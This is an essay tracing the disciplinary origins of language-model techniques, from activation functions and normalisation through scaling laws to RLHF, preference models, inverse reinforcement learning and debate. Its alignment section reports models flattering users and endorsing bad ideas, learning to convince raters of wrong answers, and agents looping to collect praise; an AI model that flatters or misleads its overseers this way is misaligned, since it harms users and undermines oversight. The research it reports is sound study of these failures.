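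Of the techniques in this section, the ReLU has the best claim to a biological source. Fukushima used the function in a model of the visual system in 1969, and theorists had long described neurons that stay silent below a threshold and respond in proportion to their input above it. Srivastava and colleagues credit a 2009 paper from LeCun's laboratory, which showed that rectification greatly improved object recognition. On the MIT CBMM panel, Hinton said that ReLUs came from two colleagues, one of them the vision scientist Hugh Wilson, who had pointed out that S-shaped functions were poor models of neurons.

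Hinton and Vinod Nair also had a mathematical reason when they introduced ReLUs to Boltzmann machines in 2010. Adding up many on-off units with the same weights and steadily rising thresholds gives a total close to ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU. But the function was already in models of neurons, and Hinton names the people who recommended it, so it counts as a borrowed mechanism. Engineers would probably have found it before long anyway, because it is about the simplest function that isn't a straight line and they had used rectifiers in circuits for decades.

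Many current language models use smoother relatives of the ReLU that researchers chose by experiment. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, tested several in 2020. He offered no explanation for their success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

### Normalisation layers

As signals pass through many layers, they can become very large or very small, which makes training slow or unstable. Normalisation layers rescale them. Many current language models divide each number in a vector by the root mean square of the whole vector:

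x̂ᵢ = xᵢ / √(ε + mean of xⱼ²),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives almost exactly the same result, because only the proportions matter. The network then multiplies each number by a learned weight.

In 1992 the neuroscientist David Heeger proposed a very similar formula for the response of a cell in the visual cortex, xᵢ² / (σ² + Σxⱼ²), where xᵢ is the cell's own input and the sum runs over a group of neighbouring cells. This "divisive normalisation" explains why a cell's response levels off as a pattern's contrast rises, and why adding a second pattern on top of the first weakens the response. The formula for language models has the same form when squared.

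Hassabis and colleagues say that recordings from the visual cortex directly inspired the normalisation in convolutional networks, and they cite Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper. That paper contains no such formula, but the general claim is fair for AlexNet. Its designers divided each unit's output by a measure of its neighbours' activity, and compared this to how real neurons inhibit one another. This normalisation lowered the network's error rate by a little over one percentage point. Two years later, researchers at Oxford found that it didn't help their deeper networks, and it soon fell out of use.

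The normalisation in language models has a different history. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples. Standardising a network's inputs before training was already a known trick from statistics, and they extended it to all of the network's layers. Their image network matched the accuracy of an earlier one in a fourteenth of the training steps. They knew about divisive normalisation, but mentioned as a drawback that it discards the overall scale of the signal. Their explanation of why batch normalisation works was probably wrong, since later experiments suggest that it mainly makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change.

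Layer normalisation, introduced in 2016, does the calculation within a single example, which suits text better. The current formula is a simplified version of it. Researchers worked out the connection with Heeger's formula in 2017, so the method used in language models closely resembles that formula but wasn't borrowed from it. AlexNet's version was borrowed, but designers discarded it.

### Residual connections

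In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain convolutional network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the training data, so overfitting couldn't explain the difference. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training didn't find that solution.

Kaiming He and colleagues therefore added each block's input x to its computed result F(x), so that the output is y = x + F(x). To pass x on unchanged, the block only has to make F zero. The slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 gives the error signal a direct route back through the network. With this change they trained a network of 152 layers, and a combination of such networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57%. Every transformer layer uses the same addition, so a developer can skip a layer without cutting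 off the signal.

Kaiming He and colleagues compare residual networks with methods from numerical analysis and image retrieval. The closest precursor was the highway network, which Schmidhuber's group had published a few months earlier. It adapted a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed in the 1990s, after Hochreiter analysed why error signals fade.

The comparisons between residual networks and the brain came afterwards. In 2016 Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio related the networks to feedback loops in the visual cortex. In 2023 a complete map of a fruit fly larva's brain showed shortcuts that bypass several layers. Neuroscientists had known for decades that some connections in the cortex skip stages, but this doesn't seem to have inspired residual networks.

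### Adam

Stochastic gradient descent uses one step size for every weight, although some weights have much steeper slopes than others and all the estimates are noisy. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba proposed Adam in December 2014 to deal with both problems. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the slope g and another, v, of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

It then changes the weight by −ηm/√v. This formula omits a small constant and a correction for the first steps. If one weight's slope is always 100 and another's is always 0.01, both weights move by η at each step. If a slope keeps switching between +1 and −1, m stays near zero while v stays near 1, so the weight hardly moves.

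Kingma and Ba combined two optimisation methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, which also scale each weight's steps by its past slopes. Averaging the slopes goes back to the "heavy ball" method that the mathematician Boris Polyak published in 1964, in which the search gathers momentum as if rolling downhill. None of this came from the study of brains. In 2021 Laurence Aitchison and colleagues proposed that real synapses also adjust how fast they learn, according to how uncertain their proper strength is, but even if they are right, the resemblance was noticed only after these methods were invented.

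Variants of Adam became the standard way to train language models. A newer alternative, Muon, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It uses an iterative method from numerical linear algebra to make each update about equally strong in every direction. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights.

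## Next-word prediction, scaling and hardware

Dropout, residual connections and Adam help a network learn, but someone still has to choose its task. Language models learn to predict the next word. That task came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages efficiently, about fifty years before anyone trained a large neural network on it.

### From Shannon to speech recognition

Claude Shannon founded information theory at Bell Laboratories in 1948. A sender who knows which messages are likely can give them short codes. The ideal code for a message of probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so a word with probability 0.25 takes two bits. Anything that assigns probabilities to the next word can therefore compress text, and better predictions give shorter codes. A language model's loss, −ln p averaged over the words, is the average code length in different units. In *Perplexity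 and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) still describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

Shannon also generated imitation English by picking each word according to the one before it. The mathematician Andrey Markov had used the same kind of model in 1913, on the vowels and consonants of a poem by Pushkin. In 1951 Shannon measured how predictable English is by asking people to guess a text letter by letter. One person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try. By then psychologists were already borrowing from Shannon. In 1950 George Miller, who later started WordNet, and Jennifer Selfridge tested people's memory with imitation English like his.

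Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took the idea to IBM's speech recognition group in the 1970s. The group treated a recording as a garbled version of a message and looked for the words W that maximised

P(W) × P(sound | W).

The first factor is a language model. IBM estimated its probabilities by counting. If "the United" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "States" follows 700 times, the probability that "States" comes next is 0.7. In 1977 the group introduced perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

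Noam Chomsky, the best-known linguist of the time, thought next-word prediction was a dead end. He argued in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse were equally unlikely to have occurred before, so statistics could not be used to tell which was grammatical. In 2000 Fernando Pereira tested this with a small statistical model that sorted words into classes, and found that it made the grammatical order about 200,000 times more probable than the reverse.

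Next-word prediction is thus a borrowed mechanism, and its source is mathematics and electrical engineering. Its inventors needed people only as a measuring instrument.

### Word vectors and Elman's network

Predicting the next word by counting word sequences quickly becomes impractical, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word sequences, most of which never occur in any collection of text. A model based on counts also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so training on "the cat is walking in the bedroom" teaches it nothing about dogs running in rooms.

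In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues solved both problems by giving each word a vector of several dozen numbers and feeding the vectors of the preceding words into a neural network. Backpropagation adjusted the vectors along with the weights, so words that tend to be followed by similar words ended up with similar vectors. On a collection of about a million words, the network had a perplexity of 252, down from 312 for the best counting model. Training on a larger collection took three weeks on 40 processors.

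Linguists had stated the principle behind such vectors decades earlier. Zellig Harris observed in 1954 that words with similar meanings, such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor", occur in similar surroundings. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Latent semantic analysis turned this principle into a learning procedure in 1990. Its inventors, several of them psychologists, made a table of how often each word occurs in each document and used a standard method from linear algebra to compress it to a hundred or so columns. Two words that never appear together can then get similar vectors, because they appear with the same other words. In 1997 two of the psychologists, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, reported that they had used such vectors to answer the synonym questions in an English test and got 64% right, about as many as foreign applicants to American colleges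 did. They offered the method as a theory of how people learn vocabulary.

Bengio and colleagues knew of this work but learned their vectors by prediction. They traced the idea of representing symbols as patterns in a network to Hinton in 1986 and Jeffrey Elman in 1990. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that the two approaches are similar, by proving that word2vec, Google's popular method for learning vectors by prediction, in effect compresses a table of which words occur together. Brain and behaviour science therefore has a good claim to credit for word vectors, shared with linguistics, although a network trained to predict words would very probably have developed them even if nobody had read Firth.

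Elman, a psycholinguist in San Diego, deserves more credit than histories of language models usually give him. His network processed a sentence one word at a time. After each word, it copied its hidden units' activity into "context" units, which fed back in with the next word and gave the network a memory of earlier words. Elman trained it only to predict the next word, using 10,000 short artificial sentences made from 29 words. He then averaged the hidden activity for each word and grouped the words by similarity. The groups separated nouns from verbs, living things from objects, and people from animals, although Elman had not given the network these categories.

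Elman wanted to know how children could learn grammar without being corrected. Engineers adopted his network design, and Tomáš Mikolov described his influential 2010 language model as an Elman network. This counts as a borrowed mechanism, even though transformers later dropped the recurrent part. The part of Elman's work that remains is the finding that prediction alone can teach a network categories, which developers of language models now rely on. They could have got the task of predicting the next word from IBM.

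### Scaling laws

Elman's network had 150 hidden units. Deciding how much larger to make a network, and how much text to give it, was guesswork until researchers began to fit scaling laws. One from 2022, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, predicts the loss L from the number of weights N and the number of words or word pieces D in the training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because text is never fully predictable. The other terms are the penalties for a finite network and finite data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a developer has to trade one penalty against the other. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For two DeepMind models with similar budgets, this gives:

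| Model | Weights | Word pieces | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, did better on nearly every test.

According to an earlier set of scaling laws, networks should be more like Gopher. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and Sam McCandlish, who had also trained in physics, led the work on those laws at OpenAI in 2020. They found that loss fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in computing power, a power law that held over many orders of magnitude. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure and temperature without describing individual molecules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) likewise groups scaling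 laws with the laws of Boyle, Hooke and Ohm.

Physicists mainly contributed this method of varying a quantity over a huge range and looking for a simple regularity that does not depend on the details. They did not explain the regularity. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the mechanism as still under investigation, though the regularity can be compared to the behavior of physical systems near a phase transition. Physicists were not indispensable either, since a group at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar power laws in 2017. But the OpenAI team used theirs to argue that much larger models would be worth the money, and soon built GPT-3.

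The 2020 scaling recipe was wrong about how to divide computing power between model size and training data. Later researchers traced the error to experimenting on small networks, leaving word vectors out of the count of weights, and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

### The bitter lesson

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first and then holds them back. In chess, Go, speech and vision, the methods that did best were general ones, search and learning, that kept improving with more computing power. IBM's speech recognisers, for instance, beat systems that contained far more knowledge of phonetics. The essay is often taken to mean that ideas hardly matter, which the predictable fall in loss as computing power grows may also suggest.

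The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that human ingenuity was still needed, but in a different place. People had to design convolutional networks to assume that an object stays the same when it shifts. His point also applies to Sutton's own examples, because people had to invent the general methods too. Backpropagation came from calculus, temporal-difference learning partly from animal psychology, and next-word prediction from information theory. Large amounts of computing power did not improve language processing until researchers had a method that could use it.

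Sutton would probably accept most of this, since he argues in the essay for building in methods that can discover things. He warns against copying what people know, but his argument allows copying how animals learn. Brain and behaviour science offers both kinds of idea. So far, ideas about how animals learn seem to have lasted longer, although local receptive fields, copied from the visual cortex, were useful for thirty years before anyone had enough data to do without them.

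### How much of the gain came from ideas

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure how much algorithms have improved. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which a given amount of data or network size counts for more each year. They count any improvement that growth in size and data can't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technical progress, as the economic growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

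By this measure, the computing power needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months. From 2014 to 2023, algorithms produced a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, while the computing power used grew about a million-fold. In a second calculation, which averages over the order in which the factors are added, scale accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

The 22,000-fold estimate is less certain than it sounds. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time. At 22 months, nine years would give a gain of only about 30-fold. They also can't separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better text, and they never observed a gain close to 22,000-fold between two actual models.

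Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation each network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements, including newer activation functions and positional encodings, cut computation by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older recurrent network, but combining the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain.

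The rest of the gain appeared when they made the networks larger. Their older design was the LSTM, the recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced in the 1990s. At a loss threshold of 3.4 the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, and at a more demanding 2.5 it needed 29 times less. Extending these curves to the budgets of 2023 gives:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
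|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Hoffmann's balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| The other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two innovations therefore account for 88% of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues' total is about a sixth of Ho and colleagues', and the two studies also disagree about the transformer, whose contribution Ho and colleagues estimated at about 7-fold. The larger estimate for the transformer rests on a long extrapolation, because no network in the experiments had more than 29 million weights, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change it greatly. The pattern is more believable than the exact numbers. It also implies that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. The efficiency of successive models seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but the same models show a constant twofold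 advantage over an ordinary transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that algorithms may work best with large budgets because companies were increasing their budgets while they looked for algorithms. With less hardware, researchers might have found improvements that suited small networks.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied both the training text and the network. They combined the published recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, trained small models on the combinations and gave them multiple-choice tests. Better text reduced the computation needed 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it only 3.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues had left text out of their total and guessed that improving it would reduce computation threefold at most. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit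 less from careful selection of text. They also doubt that research on network design was mainly meant to save computation, since much of it made larger training jobs possible by keeping numerical values from growing out of control or memory from running out.

Separating ideas from computing power is somewhat artificial, because each was worth little without the other. But the studies agree that the innovations with the largest measured gains since 2012 are the transformer, a corrected scaling law and better-filtered text, none of which came from the study of brains or behaviour. However, the baseline for these measurements is an LSTM that already used artificial neurons, word vectors and a prediction task, so they leave out whatever psychologists contributed to those.

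### Faster progress and undisclosed methods in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of code therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

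Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data for the evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law with steady growth in computing power, the decline would have gradually slowed.

The bend in the curve could reflect a burst of new ideas, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. The early part of the curve fits this explanation, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz also mentions possible distortions, such as the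 small test sample and a change in how the models split text into pieces, but doubts that they explain the bend.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company published the results without the methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of more computation from the effect of using it better. The chart would still not show whether the better use came from a new network design, better text or research on the hippocampus.

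Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in December and stressed that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

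Secrecy affects the longer record too. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models from 2022 to 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to computing power, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier, while improvements shared by the whole field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. Among smaller models, some companies used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. The regression can show that such an advantage exists but not its source, which might be a clever algorithm or training on the outputs of a larger model. Histories of AI's ideas, whichever discipline they favour, can therefore cover only the published ideas, and they become less complete from about 2020 onwards.

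### Ideas that suit the chips

Computing power also influenced which ideas survived. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a method wins because it suits the available chips, whatever its other merits.

Graphics processors do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so they are best suited to methods that use each number many times. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about two billion operations on three million numbers, or nearly 700 operations per number. Multiplying one such matrix by a single vector takes only about two operations per number, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. In training, transformers process a whole text at once through large matrix multiplications. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, so its work is closer to multiplying a matrix by a vector,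 though processing many texts together lets it use each number more often.

Engineers designed these chips for video games, without a theory of intelligence in mind. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let scientists program them for other work. Two years later, researchers at Stanford trained networks on them up to 70 times as fast as on ordinary processors. Chip makers have since adapted their chips to the dominant network design, the transformer. Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022 had circuits for what the company called a "Transformer Engine", which made it even harder for other network designs to compete.

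Several ideas closer to how the brain works run poorly on this hardware. Most neurons are silent at any moment, which saves the brain energy, but a graphics processor gains little from skipping zeros scattered through a matrix. Hinton's capsule networks, a 2017 attempt to represent objects and their parts more as people do, ran so poorly on existing software that two Google engineers used them in 2019 as an example of how the field's tools had got stuck. Sometimes reorganising the calculation is enough to solve the problem. The error-correcting memory that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed in 2021 had to be updated word by word, and it became practical for large models only after Songlin Yang and colleagues recast the calculation as matrix multiplications in 2024.

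So the failure of a brain-inspired method to catch on is weak evidence that the idea was bad. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that some improvements help only modestly in small networks and much more in large ones. A method could even do worse in small networks. A neuroscientist with such an idea would need a great deal of computing power to find out that it worked, and most computing power now belongs to companies that have already built around the transformer.

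## Where the training methods used for alignment came from

Pretraining on more text makes a model better at predicting what comes next, but a good predictor will continue an insulting document as readily as a helpful one. Developers therefore train their models further to behave as intended. These training methods come from a wider range of disciplines than the transformer or the scaling laws do, including psychology, statistics, economics, control theory, complexity theory and law. Psychologists contributed more here than in most of the earlier cases, and neuroscientists contributed almost nothing.

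In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which of two outputs people will choose. Its scores then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning, usually with policy gradients. The comparisons and the reward model have a separate history that begins with handwriting.

### Thurstone's scale and Bradley and Terry's formula

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities for which nobody has a ruler, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) assumes that each specimen produces a reaction somewhere on an inner scale, and that the reaction varies from one occasion to the next. The judge picks whichever specimen produces the stronger reaction at that moment. If two specimens are far apart, the judge nearly always picks the same one, and if they are close, the choices split. The split therefore reveals the distance. In the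 simplest version,

S₁ − S₂ = √2 σx,

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens, σ is the spread of the reactions, and x converts the share of choices into standard deviations on a normal curve. If judges pick the first specimen 76% of the time, x is about 0.71 and the specimens are one σ apart.

Thurstone later called this unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*. His *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that no objective test can determine whether a judgment is correct, because the method uses only the proportions of similar judgments. Similarly, a reward model learns what raters choose but gets no separate information about whether they chose well.

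The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version in 1952 that is easier to calculate with. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled that his interest came from taste tests, where tired palates make it better to compare a few samples at a time. Each item has a positive "worth", and the chance that a judge picks it over another is its share of their combined worth. If we write worth as eʳ, where r is the reward, this becomes

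P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula is the softmax used in the transformer, applied to two items.

To train a reward model, developers replace the worths with a network's outputs and minimise −ln P for the choices people made. Suppose the output for A is 1 higher than the output for B, which gives A a probability of 0.73. Each time a rater picks A, training widens this gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B, and each time a rater picks B, training narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73% of raters pick A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

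The developers of RLHF clearly borrowed its comparison model. They cite Bradley and Terry, as well as the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and use the formula almost unchanged. The formula would surely have arrived anyway, since the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1929 for ranking chess players and Lester Ford found it independently in 1957. Combining it with backpropagation was not new either, because researchers at Microsoft had used it in 2005 to train a neural network on pairs of search results.

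### Judges who disagree

Thurstone had warned about the judges. He thought it safe to combine the judgments of many people only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains a small example, in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each taster judged every pair of diets five times:

| Diet | Judge 1 preferred it | Judge 2 preferred it | Total |
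|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

Each judge had clear preferences, but the diets seem to hardly matter when the judges' choices are added together. If the judges had the same tastes, there would be a less than 2% chance of their disagreeing this much. A reward model trained on the totals would put diet 2 ahead of diet 1 by about 0.5, whereas Judge 1's choices imply that diet 2 is ahead by 2.2 and Judge 2's imply that diet 1 is ahead by 0.6. The usual single reward model also pools people who disagree about politics or tone, and it describes neither group.

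The formula also assumes that options can be ranked on a single scale of preference. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C equally often, the formula requires that they choose A over C 88% of the time. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed a set of gambles for which some people reliably preferred each one to the next but the last to the first, a pattern that no set of rewards can reproduce. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists a more basic assumption as the method's first, that human preferences exist.

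The model is still useful despite these problems. Bradley had fitted it to a lot of data from food and consumer tests and found that it usually worked well. When it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

### Clicker training and backflips

Another group of researchers took the idea of human feedback from animal training. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, took the word "shaping" from Skinner, who used it for the gradual method that had taught a pigeon to bowl. Programmers had already used clicker training, in which a click stands in for food, on robotic and simulated dogs.

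Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, learned to predict how much a person would approve of each action, then took the action with the highest prediction. It ignored later rewards, on the theory that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences. Human feedback made learning fast but limited how good the player became. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* reported that TAMER cleared about 66 lines per game by its third game, when programs learning from the score had cleared five at most. The best of those programs eventually cleared more than 586,000.

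Animal trainers adjust their standards as the animal improves, and people do the same with machines. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog using a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, so every worker eventually saw the same mediocre step. Workers gave that step +9.8 on average if the dog had previously behaved badly, and −10.8 if it had behaved well. A program that treats such feedback as a fixed reward will misinterpret it. Earlier studies found that such programs can learn to go round in loops that keep earning praise.

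Asking raters to compare two options partly avoids the problem of shifting standards, because a rater who has become stricter will mark down both. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and trained a reward model on their choices. At the same time, a reinforcement learner tried to maximise the reward that the model predicted.

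With 700 comparisons, their system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, without access to the true reward. With 5,500, it learned to play most of seven Atari games, and on some it did as well as a system trained on the score. People had judged less than 1% of what it did. It also learned to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. On a racing game, it beat the comparable system trained on the score because the raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, reinventing what Skinner called shaping without being told to.

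Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER, but describe its algorithm as less similar to theirs than the algorithms in earlier work on learning from preferences. Animal training was therefore at most a loose inspiration for RLHF. Christiano and colleagues' main contribution was to make learning from preferences work with deep networks at a reasonable price. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation.

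### What the raters liked

OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight version of InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. But the people who supplied the training comparisons agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still uses Bradley and Terry's formula and still depends on what raters like.

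Psychologists had long known that a judge's impression of one quality in a person affects how they rate that person's other qualities. Thorndike, who had earlier studied cats in puzzle boxes, described this halo effect in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of soldiers' intelligence, physique and character agreed too closely. In 1961 Donn Byrne showed that people like a stranger more if the stranger shares their opinions.

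Both effects have since appeared in language models. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that rewarding length alone could reproduce most of the gains from RLHF in their experiments. The same year, Anthropic researchers reported that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. That October, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that users rated flattering answers as better.

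Training can also make mistakes harder to find. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave raters only a few minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing the raters but no better at the task, and they accepted wrong answers more often. Psychological research on human judgment would have been a reasonable guide to all these failures, but researchers had to experiment on the models to learn how large the failures would be.

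### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward from observed behavior rather than from people's judgments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. They were partly interested in animals. Someone modeling a foraging bee might assume that it wants only nectar, when it may also be weighing distance, wind and predators.

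But engineers and economists had posed the problem decades earlier. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) cites a 1964 paper by Kálmán, of the Kalman filter, who asked which cost functions a given controller would minimise. In 1987 the economist John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used the mileages at which Zurcher replaced the engines to estimate how he weighed the cost of a new engine against that of running an old one.

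Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, for instance, anything a person does is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A popular method from 2008 instead assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its long-term value, so better actions are more likely but people still make mistakes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that economists, including Rust, had reached the same formula "from a completely different analysis". Computer scientists have also borrowed directly from economics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) uses a 1993 shortcut from that field to avoid solving the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward.

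AI researchers borrowed this problem from fields that had already solved much of it. Behavioural economists had also documented the main obstacle: people don't reliably act on their own preferences. If Zurcher replaced engines late, the engines may have been expensive, or he may have been putting off an unpleasant bill. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observing behaviour isn't enough to separate a person's preferences from their errors, even with a bias towards simple explanations. Inverse reinforcement learning is useful for robots that learn from demonstrations, but developers of language models mostly rely on explicit judgments. Christiano and colleagues had given one reason, which is that people can recognise some good behaviour they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a strangely shaped robot.

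### Debate and complexity theory

All these methods become less reliable when a task is too hard for people to judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two models should debate the answer in front of a human judge, with a reward for the winner.

The argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win in a chess position within ten moves, counting both sides' moves. With 30 options at each move, there are about 590 trillion possible games. If one debater plays White, the other plays Black, and both play perfectly, the judge has to check only the game they produce. Theorists proved in 1981 that alternating choices of this kind let a judge with limited time settle a class of problems called PSPACE. A judge who checks only one side's evidence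 can settle the problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

Irving and colleagues kept this structure recognisable, so it counts as a borrowed mechanism. They combined it with self-play, which game programs had used since Samuel's checkers player. The theory didn't establish whether people are good enough judges, and in 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, argued in an essay that AI safety needed social scientists to find out.

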